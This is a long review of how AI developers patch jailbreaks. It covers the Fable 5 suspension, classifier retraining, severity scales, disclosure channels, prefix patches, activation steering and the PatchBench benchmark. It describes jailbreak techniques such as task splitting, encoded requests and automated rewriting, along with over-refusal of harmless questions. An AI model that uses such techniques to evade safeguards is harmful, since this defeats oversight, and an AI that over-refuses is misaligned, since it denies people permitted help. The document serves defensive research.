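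The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July. In *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to tell the government about malicious use, look for and address security problems, and contribute to standards for later models. Herrera and Nolan note that, according to press accounts, officials insisted during the talks on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic did not provide such guardrails, and Vassilev's proof, which came from another part of the Commerce Department the same month, implies that no developer could.

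Moussouris thought the repair had done the damage she predicted. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* points out that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos. Attackers could keep using GPT-5.5 and other capable models. She had no count of blocked requests either, so her post supports Anthropic's admission but doesn't show how large the effect was.

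### Loosening the filters again

Anthropic's next change to Fable 5's filters, on 7 August, was to its separate biology classifier, which had been over-blocking since launch. The problem was unrelated to the Amazon report. Anthropic took advice from internal and external experts on changes to the classifier's constitution, the set of rules from which Anthropic generates training examples. Blocked requests now go to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

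The revised classifier allows more everyday health questions and clinical work, but still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. The pharmacist's question could fit either category because it is a clinical question about a poison. Anthropic defends this caution by citing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with such work could come from a drug company or from someone who wants the poison.

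The August announcement reported a fall of about 85% in all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which accompanied a new version of the model on 1 September, applies the same percentage to a different quantity, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, because a fall of 85% could leave many wrongly blocked requests or very few, depending on how many there were before.

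The September announcement has a similar problem with cybersecurity. Anthropic promises 60% fewer false positives in one place and around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool, in another. Part of the drop comes from Anthropic now allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Suppose a filter blocked 100 requests last month, and 40 of them were for this kind of search. Allowing those requests would remove 40 blocks even if the filter got no better at telling attackers from defenders.

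That rule change also undid much of the June patch. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in code, and Anthropic trained a classifier to prevent this. Two months later, the company let the general public use Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities but still blocked exploit development. When the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, the model identified known vulnerabilities and, in some scenarios, wrote inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic noted that its current policy permits both.

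The system card comes closer to a proper measurement of side effects. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Sampling real traffic is a sensible way to learn what ordinary users will experience, although errors by the grading model carry over into the result. But the comparison uses Fable 5 "at launch", before the June classifier existed, so there is still no published measurement of the June patch's own side effects.

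Anthropic found no clear loss of robustness from the looser rules. In its own tests, an automated attacker found Fable 5.1 about as hard to jailbreak as Fable 5. A contractor, Trajectory Labs, tested the new model for roughly 74 hours with over 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 candidate breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that were each permissible. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, always with the help of a second, weaker model. Such attacks seem hard to patch, because the filter should not block any of the individual requests.

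Developers had complained about the interventions for months. One company founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

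### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

In June the two sides had no agreed scale for rating the severity of the Amazon finding. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to find its level.

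| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools or weaker models can do the same | the output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | works on a single vulnerability | works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | needs skilled prompting and many retries | works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | already public |

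If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for instance when the developer has no quick way to patch the jailbreak, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model found it today, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The same jailbreak with the same result would have rated as more severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw.

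Measuring against existing tools is reasonable for estimating how much an attacker gains. But it also means that a developer can stop counting a jailbreak as serious without anyone patching it, because other companies' models have caught up. The score also depends on who chooses the comparison. Based on Anthropic's tests with weaker models, the Amazon finding would presumably score zero for capability gain and go no further. An official who thought the technique could expose rarer flaws would score it differently, and the scale has no rule for settling that disagreement.

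CNAS proposes that the government assess reported jailbreaks. It did not take a side on how serious the Amazon finding was, and blamed the crisis on the lack of a standing process. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. Three of the proposal's four axes roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Depending on the assessed risk, the response could range from a patch, through broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. In June officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and later the same day issued the order that led the company to cut off all users.

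### Getting reports to the people who can act on them

Amazon could contact Anthropic directly, and Amazon's chief executive could contact the Treasury Secretary. Most people who find a jailbreak can do neither, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons, both require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The developers also grade the reports themselves, although they have an interest in playing them down.

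In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting channel, for cybersecurity jailbreaks only, that avoids some of these problems. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic treats cybersecurity differently because of outside pressure, since they don't think the risk from chemical and biological weapons is any smaller.

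They want developers to publish their grading rules, keep reporting channels open all year, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is out. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The clearinghouse would alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give developers a limited period for repairs, and publish how long each one took. University researchers released an early version of such a reporting system in July 2026. The tool, FLARE-AI, sends reports about AI systems into CERT's existing process, but developers can still choose not to engage with it.

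A deadline for repairs makes sense only if developers can repair jailbreaks reasonably fast. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples.

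## Filters retrained from a few examples of a new attack

The idea that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of release, and a decade of research on a similar problem in image recognition had made little progress. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and retrain the filter as soon as one appears, instead of waiting for an unbeatable filter.

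### From one example to a thousand

Suppose the developer has a single example of the scattered-program trick, which someone used to ask about a nerve agent. A filter retrained on that one prompt might learn to recognise only the nerve agent or that particular program, and fail to recognise the trick in other prompts. Before retraining the filter, Peng and colleagues therefore have a language model summarise how the jailbreak works and write new prompts that apply the same trick to other forbidden requests, such as one about explosives. In their experiments, they requested 1,000 of these prompts for each kind of jailbreak.

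They then retrain an existing safety classifier on the real and generated jailbreaks, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Before redeploying the classifier, they set its threshold so that it refuses the same share of requests in the training data as before. They don't change the main model.

The generated prompts are not always attacks. In one case the model was supposed to write a jailbreak about bomb-making but wrote a request for a household device that warns a community of an emergency. If nobody removes such a prompt from the training set, the filter learns to block a harmless request.

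The researchers tested the method against six published kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small models that anyone can download. For each kind, they also prepared a variant that the filter never saw in training, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a known attack. In one kind, the attacker encodes the request. The filter trained on simple letter-shifting and numeric codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

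With one example of each kind of attack, the retrained filter cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%. Adding the generated prompts to the original training examples reduced the success rate across all test attacks from about 12% to about 1.3%. The team also had a model write text patterns to match each jailbreak. These patterns worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the filter did.

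These results are impressive given only one example, but the test attacks came from fixed sets, so no attacker could probe the retrained filter and adjust. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knows how the method works may be able to design attacks around it.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. All five methods that the team compared made the system refuse more harmless requests. The team describes the increase from retraining the filter as minimal, but acknowledges that the true increase may be larger. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so the filter may partly have learned to recognize that collection. Automated tools had also screened the collection for inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the borderline questions that a filter is most likely to get wrong, such as a pharmacist's question about nerve-agent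 antidotes. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the filter handles such questions.

Rapid response also lets the first few attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues think it suits cases where a single success does little damage and an attacker needs the jailbroken model for a long time. The patch comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

### Filters trained from written rules

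*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for training filters from a constitution that lists forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the constitution forbids topics such as purifying restricted chemicals but permits others, such as naming common medications and explaining school chemistry.

A model without safety training writes questions and answers on every topic. Other software translates and rewords them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developer trains the classifiers on the results and on a large pool of ordinary harmless text. When a new danger appears, the developer edits the rules and generates a new training set. The permitted list matters for side effects because it gives the filter examples of harmless requests that resemble forbidden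 ones.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault that retraining the classifier could not have fixed, because the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had signalled it to stop.

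The 3,000 hours of human testing were on a prototype that refused considerably more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which raised the share of live traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. That version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. No single classifier had both gone through the long human test and shown the low refusal rate.

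Further testing exposed the weaknesses that led Anthropic to judge each answer together with its question. Cunningham and colleagues compared the old design with three successors. They paid testers to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and counted an attack as a serious break if it got useful answers to more than five.

| Design | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Serious breaks found | Live traffic refused |
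|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses much less compute, and the evidence for this is convincing. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

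It is also hard to tell whether the final design is stronger than the third. Testers found one serious break in 198,000 attempts on the final design, and would have found about 1.7 at the third design's rate of failure. They found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the third design's bounty programme also produced none that got full answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

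The 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A chemist could therefore face a much higher rate.

### Repairs as routine work

Developers now treat jailbreak repair as ongoing work. While Anthropic was repairing Fable 5's filters, OpenAI had a new family of models to protect, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one repair in some detail.

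OpenAI used automated attackers to search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly impaired the model. With the safeguards on, the attacker could still complete 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it could complete none.

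That zero applies to one attack. On a broader set of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity material. OpenAI reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. It acknowledges that the new safeguards also interfere with some harmless requests, which users can retry on a less capable model.

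By September, when it was preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI had a rapid-response team on duty around the clock. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes regression testing, in which staff replay the jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that the new system still blocks them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that new automated attacks followed. Replaying old jailbreaks is a good way to catch a repair that has stopped working, but it cannot reveal an attack that nobody has tried.

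OpenAI had also trained Astra itself to resist jailbreaks, so that less depends on the filters. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous family. For the biology tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Wrongful refusals therefore doubled, although the increase is small in absolute terms and OpenAI calls it slight. These figures compare two whole models, so they do not isolate the effect of any single repair.

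### When independent testers return

An outside tester may be a better judge of a repaired filter than the developer who repaired it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several OpenAI models before and after changes to their safeguards. In April 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to the news site The Decoder, a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked.

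AISI reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and that these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

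AISI had help that a real attacker would lack. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and it saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. It is also unclear from OpenAI's account whether AISI adapted its earlier jailbreaks in each round or found unrelated ones. The repairs were too narrow if AISI adapted earlier jailbreaks, but if it found unrelated ones, each repair may have worked as intended on a system with many other weaknesses. AISI's expectation of "similar jailbreaks" suggests that it adapted earlier ones, though not conclusively.

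On AISI's blog, no title up to 26 October 2026 announces a retest of the safeguards that either model had at launch.

Repeated repairs seem to make attacks harder. AISI's Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although every system tested could still be jailbroken. CNAS notes that newer attacks have since made jailbreaks easier to find again.

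### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, measures a model's robustness by how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built a tool that automatically recombines the basic components of known jailbreaks. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated the cost for an attacker using the tool.

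| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields tested, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated at over $14,000 |

AISI's success against GPT-5.6 is consistent with this result. FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort and relies on known techniques, while AISI used experts with inside information. The two tests suggest that GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked familiar attacks but could not stop skilled people who kept trying. FAR.AI warns that an expert could probably find many more ways past the safeguards, and reports that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

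FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It defines attacks that any leading model should withstand, and other developers already defend against all of them. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks improve, but its announcement contains no deadline for a developer to repair a newly reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers currently set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee to act on a report.

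### Do repairs need long-term work?

Peng and colleagues got their results with one example of each attack and a short training run, which makes Google's view that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix look weak. FAR.AI's findings also count against that view, because every weakness in the two models that took few resources to break, one of them Google's, belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence.

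But the history of Anthropic's classifiers partly supports Google. In one of the attacks that defeated the 2025 design, the model called dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. The classifier read the answer without the question, so more training examples could not reliably have helped. Anthropic had to redesign the filter, and published the new version a year after the old one. FAR.AI likewise says that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment.

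A developer that already has a good filter, a method for generating training data and staff ready to respond can therefore do a lot with a few examples. Google is right that building all this is slow and that some attacks will still require a redesign, but these are poor reasons to keep jailbreaks out of a disclosure programme. Retraining has to start from an example, and Peng and colleagues suggest disclosure and bug bounties as ways to get one early.

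## Patches that leave the weights alone: learned prefixes and activation steering

Retraining a filter between the user and the model leaves the model as likely to answer as before. A developer can also make the model refuse without changing its weights, either by adding a learned prefix to every input or by altering the model's activations as it runs. Both changes are easy to reverse, but it is harder to find out how they affect responses to harmless requests.

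### A prefix trained to imitate a safer model

Arif and colleagues designed their learned prefix for a vendor whose customers run its model on their own machines. The model has a safety fault, and the next major version is months away. The vendor can get answers from a safer model, the reference model, but cannot give it to every customer, perhaps because another company owns it or the customers' devices are too small to run it. The patch is a 4.71-megabyte file, while the model takes up about 13 gigabytes.

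The patch consists of 50 lists of numbers, each as long as the list that represents one token of the prompt, but they need not match any real word. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, each list holds about 4,000 numbers, so the patch adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. It can still have large effects because the model processes it along with every prompt.

Training has two stages and changes only the prefix. Arif and colleagues initialize the prefix with the numbers that represent a written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses". They collect the reference model's answers to a set of prompts, then adjust the prefix until the faulty model tends to produce the same answers token by token.

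The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*: a safe one from the reference model, *y*_s, and an unsafe one from the faulty model, *y*_u. Let *p* be the probability that the faulty model gives an answer, and *p*′ the probability once the prefix is in place. Training increases

log [ *p*′(*y*_s|*x*) / *p*(*y*_s|*x*) ] − log [ *p*′(*y*_u|*x*) / *p*(*y*_u|*x*) ].

This is positive when the prefix has helped the safe answer more than the unsafe one. Each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. Imitation alone kept the text fluent but nearly as toxic as before, while the second stage alone made it less toxic but much less fluent.

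Arif and colleagues tried the method on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, and compared it with putting a written instruction in front of the prompt.

| Fault and model | What the figures count | No patch | Written instruction | Prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language, Llama 2 7B | prompts with a toxic answer in 25 tries | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
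| Gender bias, Llama 2 7B | sentences with gendered words | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Mistral 7B | unsafe answers to 320 requests | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

The prefix did far better than the written instruction. Against toxic language on Llama 2, it also outperformed the model it was imitating. It was less effective on Llama 3, where 45.8% of prompts still produced a toxic answer.

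The gender results show that a patch can pass its test with undesirable output. Arif and colleagues asked Vicuna 7B to continue a sentence about a friend who likes grey. With the prefix, the model described an outgoing person who enjoys travel and has a creative sense of humour. When the friend liked collecting things instead, the continuation was almost word for word the same. Both answers count as successes because neither contains "he" or "she". The model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose only from 6.80 to 7.40. These two published examples don't show how often the model reused the description.

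For the harmful requests, Arif and colleagues started with models they had deliberately made more compliant through extra training. They then tested the same prefixes against three jailbreak methods, using 100 harmful requests. One method used ready-made jailbreak prompts, another added strings of characters to the end of the request, and the third, called PAIR, used another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. All three succeeded every time against the unpatched models and never against the patched ones.

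PAIR had only five tries at each request, far fewer than a determined attacker would make, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain an open question. The bigger gap is that they report no test of whether these prefixes make a model refuse harmless requests. A prefix that made the model refuse everything would also have scored zero. On the 320 harmful requests, each patched model has the same perplexity as its reference model to four decimal places, which suggests that the two gave the same refusals. If the reference model refuses too much, the patched model probably does too.

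The best evidence about unrelated behaviour comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, which Arif and colleagues ran only for the toxicity prefixes. Llama 2's score fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama 3's from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya 23, a multilingual model, fell from 49.4% to 44.0% overall and from 66% to 52% on computer security questions. A reviewer would have no reason to expect a patch against toxic language to make a model worse at computer security, and could not have discovered it by reading the patch's 200,000 unlabelled numbers.

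### Finding a direction for refusal

For activation steering, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, worked out which numbers to add by comparing harmful and harmless requests. They ran 128 of each through a model and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

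*r* = (average *h* for harmful requests) − (average *h* for harmless requests),

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer. They repeated this at every layer and at several positions in the prompt, and kept the *r* that worked best on other prompts. This *r* is the refusal direction.

To steer the model, the software adds a multiple of *r* at run time:

*h*′ = *h* + *αr*.

*α* sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then *r* would be (4, 0). Adding it to the activations of a typical harmless request would give (5, 2), so the later layers would receive the numbers they usually receive for a harmful request.

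Steering a model toward refusal on every request is a poor patch on its own, because the model then tends to refuse whatever it is asked. When Arditi and colleagues asked a steered model for three health benefits of yoga, it declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, which complicates the idea of a single direction. Refusals on safety grounds resemble each other more than they resemble other kinds, such as refusals because the model lacks an ability. However, choosing among these directions does not help a developer much, because steering along any of them leads to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

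*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, summarises evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes inside a model. Some jailbreaks stop the refusal even though the model's activations still signal that the request is harmful. A patch could therefore check the activations for that signal and steer the model towards refusal only when it is present.

### Steering only some requests

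Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a gate of this kind. They find a second list of numbers, *c*, that captures how the activations for harmful prompts differ from those for harmless ones. During each request, the software measures how closely *h* lines up with *c*, and steers only if the result passes a threshold *θ*:

*h*′ = *h* + *g*(*h*) · *αr*, where *g*(*h*) is 1 if the match passes *θ* and 0 otherwise.

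Unlike a prefix, conditional steering has a gate, and whenever the gate stays shut, *h*′ equals *h* exactly, so the patched model computes just what the old one did. A developer can run the gate on ordinary traffic without steering and count how often it would have opened. But nobody can list in advance all the prompts that will open it. The gate is in effect a small safety classifier, so it can produce false positives.

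In their own test, Lee and colleagues raised one model's refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. The harmless prompts came from the same collection of everyday instructions that they used to build the gate, and included requests that would be hard to confuse with an attack, such as naming two countries that use the euro.

The gate did worse on other material. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied conditional steering to three models and gave them two sets of maths problems. All three models scored zero on both sets. Sheng and colleagues think the gate mistook the problems for malicious prompts.

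Their own method, AlphaSteer, has no gate. Instead it calculates the push from the activations themselves:

*h*′ = *h* + *λ*Δ*h*.

Here *λ* is the strength and Δ is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list into another. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δ*h* is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to *r* for a sample of harmful ones.

For example, suppose each prompt had three activations and the third was always zero for the harmless sample. A matrix that uses only the third activation would not affect those prompts or any new prompt whose third activation was zero. A sample's null space is the set of directions it never uses, and researchers had already used this idea to limit the side effects of weight edits. Real activations seldom leave a direction completely unused, so Sheng and colleagues treat the least-used directions as empty. The push on the harmless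 sample is therefore nearly zero, but not exactly zero.

A new question gets this protection only if its activations stay within the directions that the sample covered. If the pharmacist's question has a large third activation, the software will push it towards refusal even if it is harmless.

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against seven kinds of jailbreak. The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights blocked 48.0% of the attacks without the patch and 91.9% with it. The share of harmless questions it answered, on a set designed to expose over-refusal, fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. The researchers did not test the method on larger models or on reasoning models.

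*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pushes a model's activations towards refusal and compliance at once, and sets the strength of each push separately for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks are harder to stop when their activations lie further from those of requests the model refuses, so the method pushes such prompts harder towards refusal. It pushes prompts harder towards compliance when their activations look less harmful. The researchers fit both rules by trying different strengths on sample prompts.

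AdaSteer raised the share of attacks that Llama 8B blocked from 38.1% to 91.9%, and the share of harmless questions the model answered from 94.4% to 97.9%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of harmless questions answered fell from 95.0% to 91.1%.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a more recent method that adjusts steering strength for each token, which lets an engineer see which tokens triggered steering. The method achieved better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models. In that comparison, AlphaSteer's losses were largest on Qwen 2.5 7B, although Sheng and colleagues had found only small losses on that model.

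### PatchBench: harmless questions close to a known failure

The inventors of these methods all reported good results, but on harmless questions that nobody had matched to the particular attacks. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter test in *PatchBench*. They tested the kinds of activation steering described above, which they often call activation patching.

Canesse and colleagues began by collecting real failures, since a prompt that a model already refuses needs no repair. They kept 15,314 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks and gave each one to eight open models. A safety classifier called WildGuard picked out 6,380 cases in which a model had given an unsafe answer, and another language model ranked these by how harmful the answer was. The researchers then read the top 200 cases for each model and kept 50 per model, for a total of 400 confirmed failures.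 Most concern weapons or cyberattacks, and the rest other crimes, fraud and abuse.

They built a set of 30 test prompts around each failure. Twenty are harmful: the original, ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. Of the ten harmless prompts, five keep the structure of the original but ask for something innocent, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question.

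One of the failures is a question about which chemical weapons someone could make without internationally controlled ingredients. A harmless prompt with the same structure might be a question about which cakes someone could bake without ingredients that contain gluten. A harmless prompt with the same wording might be a question about which countries have signed the treaty on chemical weapons. The pharmacist's question about atropine would belong with the second kind if he mentioned nerve agents.

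PatchBench gives each patch two scores. Harmful-neighbour correction is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts that the model refuses, and tests whether the patch stops variants. Benign-neighbour preservation is the percentage of the 10 harmless prompts that the model does not refuse, and tests for side effects close to the failure, where they are most likely.

WildGuard also classifies each answer as a refusal or not. Its labels matched the majority vote of three human readers on 92.6% of 202 sampled answers. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly labeled other answers as refusals, so the true preservation scores are probably slightly lower than published.

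Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on four of the models, using each model's own 50 failures. Each cell below lists correction first and preservation second.

| Model | No steering | Unconditional | Conditional | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
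| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |

All four methods stopped many more harmful variants, but they also made every model refuse more harmless questions. The size of that increase varied widely. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen 3B, raising correction by 52.4 points and lowering preservation by only 4.4. Unconditional steering left Gemma 4B refusing more than 70% of the harmless questions.

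Canesse and colleagues also ran MMLU before and after each patch to see whether an ordinary test of ability would reveal the damage. In the next table, the first number is the loss in preservation and the second is the loss on MMLU, both in percentage points.

| Model | Unconditional | Conditional | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 31.8 / 20.8 | 16.2 / 3.4 | 4.4 / 4.9 | 14.2 / 2.5 |
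| Mistral 7B | 36.0 / 21.6 | 7.8 / 1.2 | 3.4 / 10.3 | 3.2 / 11.9 |
| Llama 8B | 49.3 / 6.2 | 26.3 / 0.07 | 23.3 / 2.5 | 31.8 / 5.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 70.4 / 17.2 | 22.0 / 0.5 | 4.0 / 10.2 | 12.1 / 4.0 |

Conditional steering lowered Llama 8B's MMLU score by 0.07 points and its preservation score by 26.3 points. The patched model refused 29% of the harmless questions near a failure, up from 3%, which a developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed. Steering changes nothing while the gate is shut, so the gate must have opened for many of those questions, but steering can't have disturbed many answers on MMLU.

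AlphaSteer, by contrast, hardly affected the harmless neighbours on Mistral 7B and Gemma 4B but lowered each model's MMLU score by about 10 points. PatchBench's preservation score would not detect this damage because it counts only refusals, so a wrong answer to a harmless question still counts as preserved. A developer therefore needs to test both for refusals of harmless questions and for lost accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU.

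### Wording and structure

The two sets of harmless prompts help show what a patch is reacting to. If the model refuses the question about the treaty, the patch is probably reacting to words such as "chemical weapons". If it refuses the question about cakes, the patch is reacting to the form of the sentence.

On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer lost little performance on harmless prompts with alarming words but a lot on harmless prompts structured like a harmful request. AdaSteer lost substantial performance on the prompts with alarming words on the same model. Conditional steering had more trouble with structure on Llama 8B and with wording on Gemma 4B. Unconditional steering did badly on both kinds of prompt for several models.

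This matters for choosing questions to test for over-refusal. Developers will naturally think of people like the pharmacist, whose innocent questions contain frightening words. AlphaSteer on Llama 8B would have done well on a test made only of such questions, but the test would have missed requests that have nothing to do with weapons and still share their form with a jailbreak. For the scattered-program trick, such a request might come from a student who wants help with a program that joins pieces of text.

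### How far the PatchBench results reach

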